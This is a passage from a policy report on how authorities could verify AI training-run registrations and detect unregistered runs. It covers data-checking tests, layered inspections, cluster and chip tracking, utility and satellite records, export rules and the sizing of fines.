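If the transcript is true, M should usually peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then fade. Inspectors can calculate M for a sample of the data at each checkpoint. If a company had made up its checkpoints or joined the records of two runs, the peaks would be missing or would break off suddenly.

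Inspectors also measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints and look for unusual jumps. If something looks wrong, they repeat that stretch of training. Even honest repetitions never match exactly, because of small variations in the hardware. Inspectors therefore divide the difference between their result and the recorded one by the distance the weights moved during that stretch, and accept the recorded result if the ratio is small.

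Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The tests caught every type of cheating from earlier research that the team tried. Their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, and the example run is nearly 50 million times larger. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but applying the results to a run of that size is a large extrapolation.

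The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original run, before any training is repeated. For the planned example run, this would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy the whole cluster for about 28 hours. Repeating stretches of training takes more. If inspectors divided the run into 1,000 stretches and 5 per cent were false, they would have to repeat 45 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one false stretch, according to the sampling formula above. That would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold for a training run.

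All these tests can miss small additions of undeclared data. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data are the model's own attempts, which nobody can specify in advance. It would cover the first 90 days of the example run but not the last 18, during which the hacking score rose. Scher and Thiergart expect that repeating part of a run can verify practically every property of it, including its data and settings, but that assumes a complete transcript and a data centre that both sides trust.

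### Six layers, mostly unbuilt

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six largely independent layers:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips ran
- devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power or other physical signals, combined with repeating some of the work
- programmes for whistleblowers
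- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer is meant to expose a false declaration on its own. If three independent checks each miss a false entry 30 per cent of the time, all three will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears if the checks share a weakness, such as relying on logs that the developer wrote.

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for rival states that might go to great lengths to deceive each other. They think operators could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done, and that the three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the technology that it and its competitor AMD use to protect confidential computing. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

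A domestic register is easier to check, because a company that lies to its own government risks penalties and can't keep its employees from talking to officials as easily as a hostile state can. An office such as DIGIT could start with arithmetic, invoices and electricity records, then add interviews when those disagree. Even these checks require staff who understand the answers. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, California still has to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

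### Checking without taking the secrets

The cheaper checks reveal little beyond what the entry already contains. Power sensors are riskier, because researchers have worked out the design of AI models from the magnetic signals that chips give off. Detailed recordings should therefore stay at the data centre, with only the result going to the authority. A full training transcript is far more sensitive, since it contains the data, the code and the weights, so anyone who stole it would have the model.

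Three proposals are meant to limit what inspectors learn. The simplest is to file hashes. The second is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers cut off from the internet. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the developer controls what leaves the room, which might be only "pass" or "fail". The third is confidential computing, in which a chip accepts encrypted data from both sides, runs only a program that both have approved, and releases only the answer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a customer could use it to prove particular facts about a job without showing anyone the code or data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, but for testing a model rather than verifying how a company trained it.

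Requiring every developer to hand over transcripts would be hard to justify while the tests remain unproven on large models, but asking for hashes is much easier to defend. Example AI could file hashes of its data list, settings and checkpoints every week, revealing almost nothing secret, and keep the files themselves for a fixed period. The hashes would stop the company from rewriting its records after an accident and give inspectors something to test if better methods arrive, though they would not prove that the files were genuine. Storage would cost more than the filing, since each checkpoint of a model this large takes up terabytes.

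The table rates each part of the entry by how well an authority could verify it at the end of 2026, assuming it has the legal power to see company records and visit sites.

| Field | How well officials can verify it | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and owner | Well | Company filings and accounts | Who really controls a complex group |
| Chips, site and provider | Fairly well | Contracts, invoices, a visit during the run | What the chips computed |
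| Dates | Fairly well | Provider records, hourly electricity readings | Whether there was one run or several |
| Compute | Fairly well, as an upper limit | Chip-hours, peak speed, energy use | The exact total, because utilisation comes from the developer's logs |
| Security of the weights | Partly | An outside assessment | Weaknesses that the assessor missed |
| Tests and results | Partly | Repeating a test on the finished model | Earlier results, unless the checkpoints survive |
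| Internal use | Partly | Access logs, interviews | Use outside the logged systems |
| Parent or teacher model | Poorly | Checkpoints, interviews | Whether another model wrote some of the data |
| Data in outline | Poorly | A training transcript, with tests tried only on small models | Small additions, and anything from reinforcement learning |
| Purpose and planned release | Poorly | Internal plans, interviews | Whether the company meant what it wrote |

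## Finding and penalising runs that were not registered

Officials could confirm every figure in Example AI's entry without learning that a second company had trained a model of the same size and never filed. Electricity readings, site visits and interviews can only be used to check an entry that already exists. To find a missing entry, officials need a list that someone else keeps for another purpose. DHS found possible non-filers this way after the explosion at West.

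### Clusters large enough for a run

The closest match would be a register of large clusters. Owners know where their machines are and how fast they run, but no American law has required them to report this since the 2023 executive order ended.

With such a list, officials could work out how much training each site had room for. Over a full year at 40 per cent utilisation, the example cluster can perform

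100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP,

or about four runs of the size Example AI planned. If the register showed only Example AI's completed run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at that site, more than 70 per cent of the site's capacity would be unexplained. Answering customers' questions and running small experiments could easily account for the rest. Officials could ask Example Cloud for its job records and compare them with the hourly electricity readings.

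The order's threshold for reporting a cluster, a peak of 10^20 operations per second, was too high for this purpose. If a developer is willing to train for nine months, about the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, it can reach 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a peak of only

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 23.3 million) ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 operations per second,

or about 11,000 of the example run's chips. A threshold of 10^19 would cover any single cluster that could do this. Matching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would mean going ten times lower again, to about 1,100 chips, and would bring in many more sites.

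The modelling study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) finds that spreading training across many small sites can weaken this kind of detection, but that the extra cost makes it unattractive for now. Rahman recommends that owners register a cluster if it exceeds a set speed or a set amount of chip memory. Every earlier threshold, enacted or proposed, has been based only on speed. The memory test should add little burden, because ordinary research workstations fall well below the level Rahman suggests.

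### What cloud providers know

A company that rents out chips knows who rented them, how many and for how long, because it bills for them. New York's law doesn't require it to share any of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or uses other developers' models is not a frontier developer.

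American export rules come closer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began considering some chip sales to China case by case, but only if the exporter meets conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Those checks are meant to keep chips away from the wrong users, but they don't give any office a list of the customers who rent enough computing to train a large model.

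A registration law could require cloud providers to report any customer that reserved more than, say, 10,000 chips at once, and officials would look for a matching entry. Each report would cover only the chips rented from that provider, so the authority would have to add up the reports for each parent company. The reports would miss developers that own their data centres, as several of the largest do.

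### Following the chips

Those developers still have to buy their chips. The designers of AI chips know their direct customers, but often not the final ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Smugglers can divert it at any of these steps. By one estimate, they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as the example run uses. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers work from the schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling those represent.

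Congress is considering a law to track chips after export, the Chip Security Act. Under the bill, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports, the check could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip. In the last of these, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond), so

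greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in or what it is computing.

CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check, and only timed signals and physical inspections met all their criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately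 that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and its staff put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America.

In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills, so the Act may pass soon. It would do little for an American register of training runs, because the committee text quoted by Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not those that stay in the United States. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the inspections would be "periodic", and an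 owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand.

Chip tracking for a training register could be much cruder than tracking for export control. An export officer worries about a few hundred missing chips, but a registrar looking for runs above 10^26 FLOP could mostly ignore them and ask sellers to report only the very largest domestic deliveries, including resales.

### Power lines and satellite photographs

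The example cluster draws 140 megawatts. Its owner would normally need a large grid connection, which the utility would have on record. Rahman considers data centres on the scale of the largest developers impossible to hide, because they use too much power and land. Clusters near the threshold would be easier to hide. On the same assumptions, 11,000 chips draw about 15 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres and factories.

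New York's AI law does not require utilities to send these records to DIGIT. The European Union's energy-efficiency rules already require data centres to report their energy performance. The law firm HWG (2024) gives the first deadline as 15 September 2024 and says that the European Commission will publish data on sites with significant energy use. These reports could help the AI Office list large sites, although the list would also include data centres that do not train AI, such as those that run company email.

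Anyone can buy satellite photographs, so no law is needed to obtain them. They show new buildings and cooling equipment, often while a site is still under construction, but they don't show whose chips are inside. A site that generates its own electricity may be missing from a utility's records, but it still takes up land and gives off heat.

Officials could use the overlap between the utility and satellite lists to estimate how many sites both have missed, as with the chemical sites in Alabama. If the lists had 50 and 40 large data centres, with 35 on both, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 ÷ 35, or about 57, two more than the 55 that appear on at least one list. The true number is probably higher, because a small or disguised site is likely to be missing from both.

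### People who know about the run

An employee can report that a particular cluster trained a particular model and that nobody registered it, which the other sources can't show. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report violations of that law, but the law has no register, so failing to register a run doesn't violate it. In Europe, whistleblower protections cover breaches of the AI Act. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing large models, recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the United States, but treats better research on tracking computing power as even more urgent.

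Rewards may persuade some people to report violations when protection alone would not. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty that results from their report. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, but it does not cover training runs.

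A percentage reward depends on the size of the penalty. If New York collected its daily fine for a missing disclosure statement for a whole year, a 10 to 30 per cent share would be $36,500 to $109,500, and few engineers at a leading AI company would risk their careers for that amount.

Employees also have to know when a registration is missing. New York publishes its list of filers, so anyone at a large developer can check whether their company is on it. A register of runs could allow a similar check if entry numbers were published and each team received the number for its own run. An engineer whose team had no number would then have reason to ask whether the run had been registered.

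### Runs abroad and rented foreign computing

A developer can train in one country, keep its headquarters in another and sell in a third. A registration duty that applies to the developer wherever its chips are solves part of this problem. New York's duty already covers a company that trains abroad and offers its model in the state. Checking compliance is harder, because New York can't demand records from a foreign utility or send inspectors to a foreign data centre. It would have to rely on the developer's accounts, its staff, and cooperation from the other government.

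Foreign developers that rent computing outside their own country are even harder to detect. Until recently, American export controls largely did not cover such rentals. According to a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Guidance from BIS (2026) in May made clear that a Chinese company needed an American licence to receive advanced chips at its own site in any country. But it could rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre.

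A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this gap. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if the exporter knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, or in certain other places. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the example run's chips reach their stated speed with 16-bit numbers, each counts for 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, and the limit is

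12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 such chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers any rental on which a Chinese developer could realistically train a model above the New York threshold. It also adds together data centres that operate as one system.

This rule licenses access to chips, whatever the customer does with them. It will still give BIS a list of the foreign data centres with large Chinese customers that apply for a licence. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one, so nobody yet knows how many will. The rule gives the United States no comparable information about European or Gulf companies that rent chips in their own countries. To learn about those companies' runs, an American registrar would need a foreign counterpart willing to exchange at least an index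 of entries.

### The price of not filing

New York can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a disclosure statement or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of these charges comes to $365,000, which is 0.07 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the duty to file begins. It is also far less than the $4.8 million a day that the example run's 100,000 chips cost to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

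The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to send a required document, according to New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). A missing disclosure statement seems to count as such a failure, and the daily penalty is added to any other under New York State Senate's text of section 1428. Lawmakers cut the limits to a tenth of those in the original Act to bring the penalties closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

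How large a fine has to be depends on the chance of discovery. If a company would gain an amount B from staying silent, and expects officials to find out with probability p, silence stops paying on average only when

fine > B ÷ p.

Developers give New York's register little more than names and addresses. Keeping those secret is worth almost nothing to them, so a small fine may be enough to make them register. Hiding a run could be worth much more. If a company values secrecy about a run at $5 million and sees a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it. New York's daily penalty would take 137 years to reach that amount. If a cluster register raised the chance of being caught to one in two, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

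European fines are on the right scale. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. McKernon and colleagues also favour a share of turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a university team would be trivial for a large company. They don't propose a percentage, but they cite Europe's data-protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover. They also cite the $2.3 billion, or 4.6 per cent of its turnover, that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. A court might hesitate to treat a failure to register like the illegal promotion of medicines. A legislature could keep the largest fines for developers that deliberately hid a run and set much lower ones for late entries.

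If the fine is a share of turnover, a company with investors but no product may owe almost nothing for hiding a very expensive run. The €15 million alternative in the European rule prevents this. The fine could also be based on the cost of the run, so that a 5 per cent fine on a $300 million run would be $15 million whatever the company earned.

### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues mainly propose requiring businesses to check that any large model they use is registered, much as banks must check customers' identities and pharmacies must check that a real doctor signed a prescription. The authority would give each model a number and a digital certificate, similar to the one behind the padlock in a web browser. Fines would be only a backup. Companies that used an unregistered model would face fines of their own, in proportion to how much they used it and, for large companies,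 to their turnover. The duty to check could begin 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give businesses time to learn about it.

This needs few inspectors, just as medical journals needed none when they refused to publish unregistered trials. A phone maker or search company would ask the developer for a written guarantee before signing a contract. McKernon and colleagues expect the approach to work best between businesses, and see little point in prosecuting the public for using a chatbot.

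### What can work before release

The table compares the penalties for a company that has just reached New York's revenue threshold and one with a hundred times that revenue.

| Penalty | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion | Could it work before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, daily fine for one year | $365,000 | $365,000 | Yes, because the duty covers development, but only for a missing company statement |
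| New York, first violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Yes, with the same limit |
| EU fine | Up to €15 million | Up to $1.5 billion | Doubtful, because the duties apply to providers that put models on the EU market |
| Share of turnover, at 4 per cent | $20 million | $2 billion | Only if the law requires registration before training; the 2024 blueprint requires it before deployment |
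| Business users must check | Lost sales | Lost sales | No, because there are no customers yet |

A developer that uses its model only internally may never face the strongest of these penalties. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use as one of the main obstacles to enforcing even a licensing system.

Cloud providers, who are involved from the start of a run, could instead be required to check that it is registered, much as airport inspectors ask for an aircraft's papers. A provider would lose business by refusing an unregistered run, so it would need to face a fine if it didn't check.

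A legislature could also let officials halt an unregistered run until the developer files. The authority would still have to accept a complete form, and the developer could restart the same day, so registration would not become licensing. Section 1428 lists only financial penalties. With chips costing $4.8 million a day, halting the example run for one day would cost its developer more than 13 years of New York's daily fines. A company that owns its data centre has no provider to turn it away, so a halt may be the only one of these measures that would affect it during training. Officials would have to learn of the run before it ended.
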